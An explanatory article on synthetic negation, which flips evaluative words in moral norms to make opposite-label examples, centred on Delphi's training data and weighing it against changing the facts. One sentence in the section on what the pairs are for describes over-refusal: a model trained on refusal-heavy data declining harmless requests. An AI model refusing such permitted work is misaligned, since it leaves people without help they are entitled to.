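# Synthetic Negation in Moral and Preference Datasets

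## How opposite-stance examples are made

Synthetic negation makes examples for datasets used to train and test language models on moral questions. A program takes a sentence that expresses a judgment about conduct, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and reverses the judgment to produce "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". If the first sentence was labeled "agree", the second is labeled "disagree". The word or phrase that expresses the judgment, such as "kind", "wrong" or "you should", is called the evaluative word, and a sentence whose evaluative word and label have both been reversed is called a flipped example. The pair above comes from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), which describes Delphi, a model trained to predict everyday moral judgments. The same method can produce examples for teaching a model which of two answers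 people prefer or which requests it should decline.

### Judgments, actions and lopsided labels

The sentences that Jiang and colleagues reversed came from an earlier collection, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers read 104,000 one-line situations from an advice column, two Reddit forums and a corpus of short stories, and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" about each. They produced 292,000 rules, averaging about ten words. Every rule has a judgment, which is the verdict, and an action, which is the conduct being judged. Workers separated the two by hand, so "it's good to care for the elderly" became the judgment "it's good" and the action "caring for the elderly". Synthetic negation relies on this split because it changes only the judgment.

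Forbes and colleagues told the workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. People who follow that instruction write down norms they accept. Many of the rules condemn something ("It is rude to run a blender at 5am"), but the right response to a sound condemnation is still "agree". If the rules are used as statements to accept or reject, almost all of them should be accepted, so a model could score very well by agreeing with everything. Workers also estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, on a five-step scale from almost no one to nearly everyone. These estimates give some information about dissent, but nobody set out to collect statements that most people reject.

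A dataset has label balance when each possible label covers an equal share of the examples. The simplest check is to score a constant answer, meaning a model that always gives the most common label. Its score equals that label's share of the examples, *p*. If every rule is labeled "agree", *p* is 1, and adding one flipped example for each rule lowers it to one half. Jiang and colleagues had 478,000 original and reversed statements, on which the constant answer scores 50.0%. Delphi also had a task of rating bare actions, which kept the crowd workers' labels unchanged. The constant answer scores 66.1% on that task when "good" and "neutral" are merged into one class against "bad".

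Choices like this one carry over into later datasets built from earlier ones. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that they relied on only 25 datasets, some of which derive from others. Delphi's training collection combines five earlier datasets.

### Four edits to one sentence

A flipped evaluative word is only one route from "agree" to "disagree". The table takes the running example through four edits.

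| Edit | Result | Label | Synthetic negation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It is kind to protect the feelings of others. | agree | – |
| Replace the evaluative word with an opposite | It is rude to protect the feelings of others. | disagree | yes |
| Put "not" before the evaluative word | It is not kind to protect the feelings of others. | disagree | yes |
| Negate the action | It is kind not to protect the feelings of others. | usually disagree | no |
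| Change the action or its circumstances | It is kind to protect a drunk friend's feelings by letting him drive home. | disagree | no |

Changing "Protecting feelings is kind" to "Protecting feelings is rude" turns praise into blame, while changing it to "Protecting feelings is not kind" just withdraws the praise. Someone who thinks that protecting feelings is neither kind nor rude would reject the "rude" sentence and accept the "not kind" one. Both edits count as synthetic negation because they change only the evaluative part of the sentence, and a program can make them without any information about feelings.

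Negating the action is less reliable. Another rule in Delphi's data reads "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend". It is just as acceptable not to turn them down, so negating the action should not change the label. Reversing both the judgment and the action more or less restates the original norm, as in "it is rude not to protect the feelings of others". Forbes and colleagues had anticipated this. Their guidelines tell workers not to submit pairs such as "It's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned" and "It's responsible to do the chores you are assigned", because inversions are usually "trivial semantic mutations" and not worth collecting at scale.

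The word "should" makes it hard to distinguish negating a verdict from negating an action. In "they should not tell her", the "not" is attached to "should", the verdict word, but English speakers normally take the sentence to mean that they should refrain from telling her. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models as both "They should X" and "They should not X". They noted that the two forms are strictly contraries (both can be false), not contradictories (exactly one is true). Because "should" is the evaluative word here, changing it to "should not" also counts as synthetic negation.

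The last edit in the table keeps the word "kind" but changes the facts until the verdict no longer fits them. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate Delphi with variations of this sort. The model labels "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. To test it on changes of context, they used 259 actions whose contexts people had written by hand. The practical drawback of this edit is that whoever makes it has to know what would make the action right or wrong.

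### Rules, rewriting models and prompts

The simplest way to make an opposite-stance example is to edit the original using a list of opposites and a few grammatical rules. Jiang and colleagues describe their method only as "semi-automatic heuristics", but in their examples "it's okay to turn down trips" becomes "it's wrong to turn down trips". In the reverse direction, "wrong" could become either "okay" or "good", which are different claims. *TrustGPT* (2023) contains a word list that sorts Social Chemistry judgments into good, bad and okay, with "you should" under good, "it's rude" under bad and "it's normal" under okay. With a middle group, a judgment can have more than one opposite.

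Antonym rules also can't be applied to every sentence. In *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, Guan, Liu and Huang (2022) gave models a story with two candidate morals and asked which was the real one. They made the false candidate by replacing one random word of the true moral with its antonym, so that "unity is strength" became "unity is weakness". By their counts, they left out 108 of the 1,779 English examples and 112 of the 4,209 Chinese ones because the morals had no word with an antonym. The random word also may not be the evaluative one. Changing "little" to "big" in another of their morals, "Little friends may prove great friends", would hardly reverse its stance.

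A second approach trains a model to do the rewriting. In *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences*, Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki (2024) use GPT-2, a small early language model, with its weights fixed, and tune only a short learned prompt on 362 sentences. Grammatical rules then put a blank wherever a negation could go, and the model fills it. A filter removes duplicates, sentences that differ too much from the original, and sentences without a recognisable sign of negation. The system produces negated verbs ("weren't"), negations elsewhere in the sentence, and negative prefixes and suffixes, such as the "un" in "unkind", which a rule for inserting "not" would miss.

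The results vary in how closely they oppose the original. Given a sentence about people who were cooking dinner for their guests, the system produces "They weren't cooking dinner", which is a plain denial, but also a version saying they didn't care for cooking dinner, which is a different claim. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki warn that a negation can preserve or invert the label depending on the task, so the output still needs accurate annotation. Their warning also applies to synthetic negation more generally, because it reverses the label automatically without checking that the meaning has reversed too.

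Most recent work prompts a large language model, in some cases for an opposite. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) prompts for "opposite evaluative statements" on the same subject and in similar wording. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) prompts for the "exact opposite meaning", and its worked examples, which are factual sentences, mix the two kinds of synthetic negation without comment. One changes a mountain top that would "stick out of" the sea to one that "would sink in" it, while another changes "There is a warthog on Broadway" to "There is no warthog on Broadway". These examples don't steer the model toward either kind. Other prompts specify a label but not how to produce the opposite. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), where the task is to decide whether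 one sentence follows from another, the model is prompted to edit the first sentence as little as possible until a given label applies.

Fluency is no longer much of a problem with this method, but a fluent opposite can still be easy to spot. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) repeated the antonym task with fables, using GPT-4o to write "anti-morals" that reversed the true moral while keeping as many of its words as possible. Five models then picked the true moral 90% to 94% of the time without seeing the fable. Marcuzzo and colleagues had partly expected this, since real morals tend to be sensible and are often well-known proverbs, and they left opposite morals out of their main benchmark. The result is a serious problem for a test of whether a model has understood a story, but it matters less for a dataset like Delphi's, where the task is to judge the statement alone.

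Newer pipelines spend extra computation checking whether an edit has really changed the label. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edit up to 15 times in response to written feedback. On average, this nearly doubles the rate at which the label flips compared with prompting once, which suggests that single prompts often fail. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one model rewrites the text or declares the edit infeasible, and a second model judges the rewrite. If the rewrite fails, the pipeline allows one correction and discards the result if it fails again.

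### What the pairs are for

An original and its flipped example form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in one small respect and carry different labels. Since everything else is the same, only that difference can explain the change of label. The differing word need not be evaluative, as in "killing a bear to save a child" and "killing a bear to please a child."

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of examples to the training data, each edited just enough to change its correct label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), workers rewrote negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa by hand, keeping the text coherent and avoiding needless changes. Each review took roughly five minutes and cost about $0.65. One worker changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" one and raised the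 rating from 3 stars to 8. Synthetic negation is a related method that is automatic and much narrower, since it edits only the evaluative part of an example.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one. A quick way to create a rejected response is to flip the judgment in a good one. For example, if the chosen response calls an action kind, the rejected response calls it rude.

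Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Each example pairs a request with either a refusal or a helpful answer, and these are the two sides that need balancing. If nearly all the examples about a subject end in refusal, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests about it too.

The label on a film review largely describes its evaluative words, so turning the insults into praise makes the review positive. For a moral rule, the label records whether a verdict suits an action, and reversing the verdict doesn't change what made the original verdict suit the action. The dispute over synthetic negation starts from this difference. A model that learns to reject "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" may have learned something about how people should treat each other's feelings, or only that "rude" does not go with those words.

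## The case for flipping evaluative words

Jiang and colleagues do not defend synthetic negation at any length, but the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Nearly all the norms that people write down are norms they accept.
2. Reversing the judgment in an accepted norm gives a statement to reject, at almost no cost.
3. Each action then appears once with "agree" and once with "disagree", so the action alone cannot predict the label.
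4. A model that labels both statements correctly must therefore combine the action with the judgment.

### Accepted norms

Jiang and colleagues relied entirely on the first step. They labeled every original rule from Forbes and colleagues' crowd workers "agree."

Their paper includes 30 training statements, drawn at random as a prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time. Most of the "agree" statements are hard to fault ("you should stay at home and rest after surgery"), but a few are doubtful, such as the claim that following someone's advice is always good. Flipping a doubtful norm produces a second doubtful label. A defender would reply that "nearly all" is good enough, because labels that don't come from flipping also contain mistakes. In another random sample from the same training data, the question "Is being grateful for a gift acceptable from a moral perspective?"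 has the answer "It's bad".

Critics of Delphi also complained, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), that its data mix medical advice and religious rules with moral judgments. This matters less for flipping, which needs a verdict that people accept, whatever its kind.

### Cheap statements to reject

At the rates that Kaushik and colleagues paid for rewritten film reviews, writing the roughly 239,000 flipped examples in Delphi's data by hand would have cost about $155,000 and taken 20,000 hours. Norms are much shorter than reviews, so the actual cost and time would be lower, but a program can flip them for close to nothing once someone has written its rules.

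Workers who have to invent bad norms would probably choose shocking subjects, and a model could then learn that statements about hurting animals are usually false. This would be an artefact, a surface pattern that predicts the label without the intended understanding. The program avoids this because a flipped example has the same subject as its original, so the subject doesn't predict the label.

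One objection is that a program can reverse the words of a norm without producing a false statement. One of the 30 sampled statements is that you "shouldn't always wait patiently in the passenger seat" while your parents get ready to take you somewhere. It is labeled "disagree", though many people would agree with it. A defender of the method would treat such cases as noise and point out that the money it saves can pay for checking a sample.

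### What pairing rules out

A model that is given only the action, "protect the feelings of others", and not the judgment has to give the same answer to both members of the pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy across complete pairs is therefore 50%, because P(agree | action) = 1/2 for every action in the dataset.

If a dataset has equal numbers of "agree" and "disagree" statements but they are about different actions, a model could still score well by learning which actions go with which label. Complete pairs make this strategy fail for every action, because each action appears with both labels.

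The guarantee depends on how the builder splits the data. If one member of a pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, a model that has memorized the first one's label can get the second's by reversing it. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set prevents this and has no drawback.

The last step, from "the action is not enough" to "the model must combine action and judgment", is the weakest. If we ignore middling verdicts like "okay", each action has a value *a* of +1 if people approve of it and −1 if they condemn it, and each judgment has a value *j* of +1 for praise and −1 for blame. The right label is "agree" when *a* × *j* = +1 and "disagree" when it is −1. If approved and condemned actions are equally common, neither value alone predicts the product, so the model needs both. But if most actions are acceptable, a model can do well from the judgment alone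 by agreeing with praise and disagreeing with blame. A defender would answer that this imbalance comes from the norms people happened to write, and that a dataset builder can remove it by choosing as many condemnations as approvals before flipping them.

### Delphi's yes/no statements

Delphi is the largest worked example of the method. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released it in 2021 along with its training data, Commonsense Norm Bank. Norm Bank has 1,670,620 examples in three formats:

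- **Free-form** (1,164,810 examples). The input is an action or a question about one, often with some context. The output is a short verdict such as "it's rude" and a class: good, bad or discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the individual.
- **Yes/no** (477,514 examples). The input is a moral statement from *Social Chemistry 101*, either original or reversed. The output is "agree" or "disagree" and a short reply.
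- **Relative** (28,296 examples). The input is two actions, and the output is the more acceptable one.

About one example in seven is thus flipped. The replies make these examples more informative than a bare "disagree" would. Delphi learns to answer "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with "yes, it is kind", and the reversed statement, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind". The second reply restates the original judgment, so the flipped example also shows what people think of the action. Jiang and colleagues also varied the grammar, punctuation and capitalization of the statements to make the model less sensitive to their exact form.

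Delphi started as UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on commonsense questions. Training it on all three formats together took about 72 hours. The free-form and yes/no inputs began with the same task marker, and many of the actions in both came from the same source, so training on an action in one format could improve Delphi's answers in the other.

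The table gives accuracy on validation data, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3 answered a sample of 1,000 examples for each task, with 30, three or no worked examples in its prompt.

| Model | Yes/no statements | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, "good" and "discretionary" merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 98.0% | 80.4% | 93.5% |
| Delphi, built on a smaller T5 | 97.4% | 80.0% | 91.5% |
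| GPT-3, 30 examples | 82.2% | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3, 3 examples | 74.5% | 50.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 68.1% | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Constant answer | 50.0% | 40.6% | 66.1% |

Delphi's yes/no score shows that it used the evaluative word, as the argument for flipping predicts. If the validation set kept its pairs whole, an error rate of 2% means that Delphi got both members right in at least 96% of pairs. A model that ignored the evaluative word would never get both right. The score doesn't show whether Delphi also used the action, and Jiang and colleagues report no baseline that is given only the evaluative word.

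Crowd workers also rated Delphi's replies, which gives a rough check on the labels. An automatic measure, which looks for the right "yes" or "no" and a verdict of the right polarity, passed 98.1% of the yes/no replies, while the workers found 94.3% of a sample of 1,000 plausible. Reversed statements with wrong labels could explain some of that 3.8-point difference. But the free-form task, which has no flipped examples, shows nearly the same difference, 3.4 points (94.6% on the automatic measure and 91.2% from people). If flipping had added many bad labels to the yes/no data, the yes/no difference should be noticeably larger. This is probably the paper's best evidence for the defender's claim that the errors are tolerable, although people may be more lenient about one kind of reply than the other.

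### The gap between 98.0% and 80.4%

Delphi scores much lower on the three-class task than on the yes/no task, but the two tasks differ in several ways. The gap is therefore weak evidence either that the yes/no statements contain a shortcut or that flipped pairs are an unusually effective way to teach.

Most of the gap comes from the middle class, "discretionary". Merging it with "good" raises the free-form score to 93.5%, which removes 13.1 of the 17.6 points. Jiang and colleagues point out that the boundary between these two classes is often unclear. For example, eating apples is good, but Delphi classes it as discretionary, which is hardly a moral error. Yes/no statements mostly avoid this difficulty. A model can reject "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" without classifying turning them down as good or merely okay.

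The remaining 4.5 points understate the difference, because always giving the same answer scores higher on the merged task than on the yes/no task. One way to adjust for this is to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score Delphi closes. It closes 96% on yes/no statements, 81% on the merged free-form task and 67% on the three-class task. So the yes/no task is still easier for Delphi even without the middle class.

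Free-form inputs might be harder than yes/no statements because they are often longer and more complicated, like one about a man who hits heavy bags at a boxing gym because he failed a big test and wants to release his frustration. They also require the model to find a verdict, while a yes/no statement supplies one to check. But using the evaluative word as a shortcut would produce the same pattern, and would also explain why the smaller model is only 0.6 points behind on yes/no statements.

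A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the flipped examples, and compare the two on statements that people wrote and labeled. Jiang and colleagues varied the starting model, its size, the amount of training data and the share of complex situations, but did not report a version without the flipped examples. Delphi's results therefore show that a model can learn to label flipped pairs almost perfectly, but not how much those pairs contribute to its other abilities.

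### Negation in Delphi's answers

Jiang and colleagues discuss Delphi's limited knowledge of other cultures, its inconsistent predictions and its trouble with idioms. They include no separate test of negation, either there or in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which repeats the description of the flipping procedure. However, the examples they print provide some indirect evidence.

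A table in the earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues lists 27 yes/no statements with replies from Delphi and from GPT-3, which was given 30 worked examples. Ten of the statements negate the evaluative word, as in "It's not okay to judge people by their religion". GPT-3 dropped the negation in all ten replies, answering "No, it's okay" to this one. The resulting verdict is sensible for only two of the ten. Twice GPT-3 replied "Yes, you should" to a statement beginning "You shouldn't". Delphi agreed with eight of the statements and rejected the other two, one of which was "People should not apologize when they've hurt others".

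This result fits the case for flipping. Delphi had trained on almost 400,000 yes/no statements in which "not" could appear in a sound or an unsound norm, and it didn't treat the word as a sign of either. Still, ten examples chosen for display are weak evidence, and Delphi had trained on the task so much more than GPT-3 that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the flipped examples.

A larger test, designed to look for social bias, happened to include negation. Jiang and colleagues turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 38 templates and filled each with 213 groups of people. In one version, every template contains "should", and seven of them contain "should not", as in the statement that a group should not be held in slavery. Delphi disagreed with only 0.2% of these 8,094 statements. But agreeing was the correct answer every time, so a model that agreed with everything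 would have scored 100%. Flipping evaluative words is meant to correct this kind of imbalance.

Delphi's training also gave it some advantage on a task where the evaluative word changes and the facts stay the same. ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment, has a section on virtues that pairs a short scenario with different character traits. For instance, a man who wins the lottery and gives money to his brother is "selfless", not "selfish". The examples come in groups of five, and a model gets credit only if it is right about all five. After 100 training examples, Delphi scored 29.5% and UNICORN, its starting point, scored 20.1%. Training on Norm Bank evidently helped, though the gain may have come from the free-form examples. Delphi's low score also shows that a model can reach 98.0% on Delphi's own statements without handling evaluative words well in general.

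### What came after Delphi

Outside researchers studied Delphi, and *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined its moral philosophy. Delphi's makers kept working on its faults, some of which were contradictions that flipped pairs don't prevent. For example, Delphi labeled torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but labeled it "okay" if others don't see it.

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues tried to fix such errors with a second system, Delphi-Hybrid. It breaks a situation into parts, collects judgments of the parts and of paraphrases, and adds judgments from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then marks which judgments conflict and searches for the largest consistent set. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult questions from users of Delphi's public demo but lowered it by 2.0% on Norm Bank. Delphi-Hybrid enforces consistency when it answers, while flipped pairs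 can only encourage it during training.

Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with newer models. People accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers across the free-form and yes/no tasks, compared with 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4 when those models were given no worked examples. Both models are several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. They note that its data come mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States, and they recommend newer research on representing the values of many groups.

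General-purpose language models now fill the role that Delphi was built to explore. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of these models. They say the models are increasingly used as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions on their own. The tests in their survey mostly check whether a model's answers match human judgments of selected scenarios.

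## The case against flipping, and for changing the facts instead

The case against synthetic negation is that a flipped example contains no new moral information, balancing the labels can leave word cues in place, and automatic edits tend to be recognizable. Much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as reading comprehension, so it applies only partly to moral statements.

### No new moral information

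If you know that people accept "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and you know the rule for flipping, you can write the flipped sentence and its label without learning anything more about people or feelings. Formally, if *x* is the original sentence, *y* its label and *y′* the flipped label, then H(*y′* | *x*, *y*) = 0, meaning that there is no uncertainty left about the flipped label. So only about half of Delphi's yes/no statements record a human judgment of conduct.

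Unlike flipping, changing the facts requires a new judgment. Knowing that killing a bear is wrong doesn't tell you whether killing one to save a child is wrong, so somebody has to decide, and the label records that decision.

The premise is true, but it supports a weaker objection than critics might want. A model in training hasn't yet learned how "rude" or "not" changes a statement, and flipped examples can teach it that, though this is information about language rather than morality. The objection therefore applies mainly to dataset builders who count flipped examples as extra moral coverage.

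### Word cues in balanced data

As an illustration, take 100 accepted norms, of which 70 contain a positive judgment word such as "kind" and 30 a negative one such as "rude". Flipping each norm once gives 200 sentences:

| Sentences with | Agree | Disagree | Score from the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a positive word | 70 originals | 30 flipped | 70% |
| a negative word | 30 originals | 70 flipped | 70% |
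| either | 100 | 100 | 70% |

The labels are split 50/50, yet 70% of the sentences with a positive word are labeled "agree". A reader who sees only the judgment word, and answers "agree" to praise and "disagree" to blame, scores 70%. In general, if a share *q* of the original norms are positive, a reader who sees only the judgment word can score the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*.

Starting with equal numbers of approvals and condemnations lowers that score to 50%, but individual words can still reveal the label. In a second example, 100 norms use "good", "kind", "bad" and "rude" 25 times each. The program changes both positive words to "bad" and both negative words to "good".

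| Word | Agree (originals) | Disagree (flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 25 | 50 |
| bad | 25 | 50 |
| kind | 25 | 0 |
| rude | 25 | 0 |

Labels and polarity are now both balanced, but predicting each word's majority label still gets 150 of 200 right, or 75%. "Kind" and "rude" appear only in sentences that people wrote, so their label is always "agree". A short list of opposites creates this risk because several words get the same replacement. Dataset builders can avoid it by pairing words one to one ("kind" with "rude", "good" with "bad") and using both members of each pair equally often. They can also check for it by training a small classifier on the evaluative words alone, which takes very little compute.

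### Tests that hide part of the input

That check is a partial-input test, in which the tester hides something the task should require and sees how well a classifier does without it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran one on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers had read a sentence, called the premise, and written three others, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false.

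Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, which scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. But a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

The workers' shortcuts explain much of this. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something. One worker, told about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of a contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs.

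Models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis seemed to use these cues too. Gururangan and colleagues tested three, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the ones it got wrong.

A program that always flips norms by inserting "not" can create an artefact, just as a worker with the same habit can. If few of the original norms contain "not", the word will signal "disagree". But the remedy Gururangan and colleagues prefer gives some support to flipping. They warn that deleting easy examples can create new artefacts. For example, if the contradictions containing "no" were removed, "no" would point to the other two labels. They suggest balancing artefacts across labels instead. Flipping does this for every word in the action, so only the evaluative part still needs balancing.

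Using a language model in place of crowd workers can make artefacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the generated data scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on SNLI. In Mistral's sentences, 94% of the uses of "not" were in contradictions. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, as an activity incompatible with the premise. A very simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each model's data.

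These scores show that a dataset can be easy to solve for the wrong reason even when its labels are accurate. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

The study probably overstates the danger for flipped norms. Its models date from 2023 and could invent whole sentences, and their output was deliberately left unfiltered. A model that flips a norm can introduce telltale wording only in the evaluative part. But if it replaces "kind" with "inconsiderate" thousands of times, "inconsiderate" will predict the label just as "pool" did.

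### Human and generated tests of negation

A closer comparison is CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), a reading test about what negated statements imply. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and rewrote each in three ways: they paraphrased the negation, changed its scope (what it applies to) and undid it. They then wrote questions about the original and answered them for all four versions. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. The scope edit moves the guitar to the list of losses, which changes the answer to whether he could play it afterwards.

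Undoing the negation changed the answer to 77.7% of the questions, so a program that reversed every answer would have been wrong on the other 22.3%. The questions concern what a statement implies rather than whether it is true, so 22.3% isn't an error rate for flipped norms.

The careful editing seems to have kept artefacts low. A model given only the questions scored 52.3%, not much above the 47.8% from always giving the same answer. The same model scored 66.7% when it was also given the passages.

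Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tried to produce a comparable test with GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions for crowd workers gave poor results, so they wrote new prompts that led the model through each edit step by step and added filters to discard bad attempts. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared the human and generated versions without knowing which was which. They judged the generated version valid more often for paraphrases (77.4% against 64.5%), scope edits (64.5% against 61.3%) and questions (64.5% against 58.1%). The human version did better (90.3% against 83.9%) on edits that undid the negation, which are the closest to synthetic negation. Most of these differences are small, given about thirty items of each kind.

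Gill and colleagues kept only the generated items that one of them had judged valid and that people could answer consistently. They then gave both versions to five models. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the human version and the second for the generated one. A model gets credit for a group of passages only if it answers the question correctly for every passage in the group.

| Model | Original passage | Original and undone negation | All four passages |
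|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% / 79.7% | 57.1% / 55.8% | 39.5% / 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 84.1% | 51.0% / 61.5% | 37.2% / 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% / 83.1% | 57.1% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% / 81.4% | 51.2% / 57.7% | 51.2% / 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% / 76.3% | 53.1% / 50.0% | 39.5% / 38.6% |

Gill and colleagues conclude that the generated test is generally easier, with Llama as the one exception. All five models did better on the original passages, but the grouped results are more mixed. Qwen's scores also fell slightly in both columns, as did GPT-4 Turbo's on undone negations. The percentages imply fewer than 50 groups of four in each version, so one group changes a score by more than two percentage points.

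The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. Llama came first on the human-written groups of four and last on the generated ones, so someone choosing between models could have picked differently depending on whether people or a model wrote the test. This is a reason not to rely on generated edits for evaluation, at least from a model as old as GPT-4 Turbo. It is a weaker reason to avoid them in training, where, as Gill and colleagues note, imperfect synthetic data can still help.

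### What flipping inherits from its source

Other critics object to the norms themselves. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Zeerak Talat and five colleagues argue that Delphi's short sentences leave out context that people use when they judge. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently in moral dilemmas depending on whether they read them or acted them out in virtual reality. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Whether you should do your homework can be a question about your desires, your goals or the rules, and they count only the last as ethical. Flipping "should" to "shouldn't" keeps the ambiguity.

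Talat and colleagues also object to treating the typical judgment as the correct one. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight anyone can check. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and a majority can be wrong, as in their example of hostility toward Roma people in parts of Europe. They also doubt that Delphi's data are as diverse as Jiang and colleagues say, because the crowd workers have similar backgrounds.

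They don't discuss the flipped examples, but the objection applies to those too. Flipping turns one group's verdict into two labels without adding a dissenting view. A "disagree" label in Delphi's data marks a sentence that a program wrote, not a norm that people dispute.

This critique only partly supports changing the facts. Longer descriptions would help with the missing context, but they wouldn't make the workers more representative. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also rejects training a model on crowdsourced verdicts without an ethical framework.

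### Same verdict, different facts

Critics of flipping can instead keep the verdict words fixed and change the action or its circumstances so that the correct label changes. The word "kind" then appears with both labels, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. Researchers have built such data in several ways.

*Moral Stories*, a 2021 dataset by Emelin and colleagues, starts from norms in *Social Chemistry 101*. For each norm, crowd workers completed a seven-sentence story by adding a situation, a person's intention, an action that respects the norm, an action that violates it, and a consequence of each action. For "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", a worker would have to invent a person, a setting and a goal, then a considerate way and a hurtful way of pursuing that goal. Both actions share the same norm and situation, so a model can't predict the label from those alone.

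The justice section of the ETHICS benchmark has groups of four sentences that differ only in a few words. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) includes one group in which all four sentences say the speaker feels "justified in expecting my boyfriend take me to dinner", each for a different reason. The claim is reasonable if it's their anniversary or the speaker's birthday, and unreasonable if the speaker cheated on the boyfriend or his brother has died.

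Saim and Jiang show one use for such groups. They added an emotion to the sentences ("Feeling joy, ...") without changing the facts, and asked seven models to rate how acceptable each was. In up to 20% of cases, the added emotion reversed the order, putting unreasonable claims above reasonable ones. People showed no such systematic shift, and larger models were less affected than smaller ones. Because the facts separate the reasonable claims from the unreasonable ones, the groups make it easy to see when tone has outweighed the facts in a model's ratings.

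**One phrase, replaced many times.** A Japanese dataset, JCommonsenseMorality, contains pairs such as giving a 19-year-old a nonalcoholic drink, which is acceptable, and giving the same person an alcoholic one, which isn't. The legal drinking age in Japan is 20. Ohashi, Nakagawa and Iyatomi (2024), in *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement*, automated the production of more examples in three steps:

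1. A program finds the words that the two sentences share at the beginning and end, and leaves a blank where they differ.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo fills the blank in three acceptable and three unacceptable ways. The 19-year-old now gets sweets, a book or a cigarette.
3. The same model labels every new sentence as acceptable, unacceptable or unclear, and the program drops the unclear ones.

This expanded the training data from 13,975 sentences to 31,184. RoBERTa, a small language model, improved from 0.837 to 0.857 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On 244 sentences that require knowledge of Japanese customs, its F1 rose from 0.681 to 0.756.

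These gains are weaker evidence for changing facts than they seem. Ohashi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on data expanded mainly by paraphrasing existing sentences, and it scored 0.850 on the full test and 0.753 on the Japanese customs. Changing the facts improved each of those scores by less than a point.

**Reasons for and against a norm.** The last method is to add a circumstance and judge whether it makes the norm more or less convincing. This is called defeasible inference, because new information can defeat a previously reasonable conclusion. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) applied it to about 10,000 norms from *Social Chemistry 101*. Crowd workers completed each norm with "especially if..." and "unless...". For example, "It is good to respect your parents" becomes weaker if "your parents are abusive and hurtful towards you" and stronger if they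 want what's right for you. The instructions prohibited simply negating the norm, which excludes synthetic negation.

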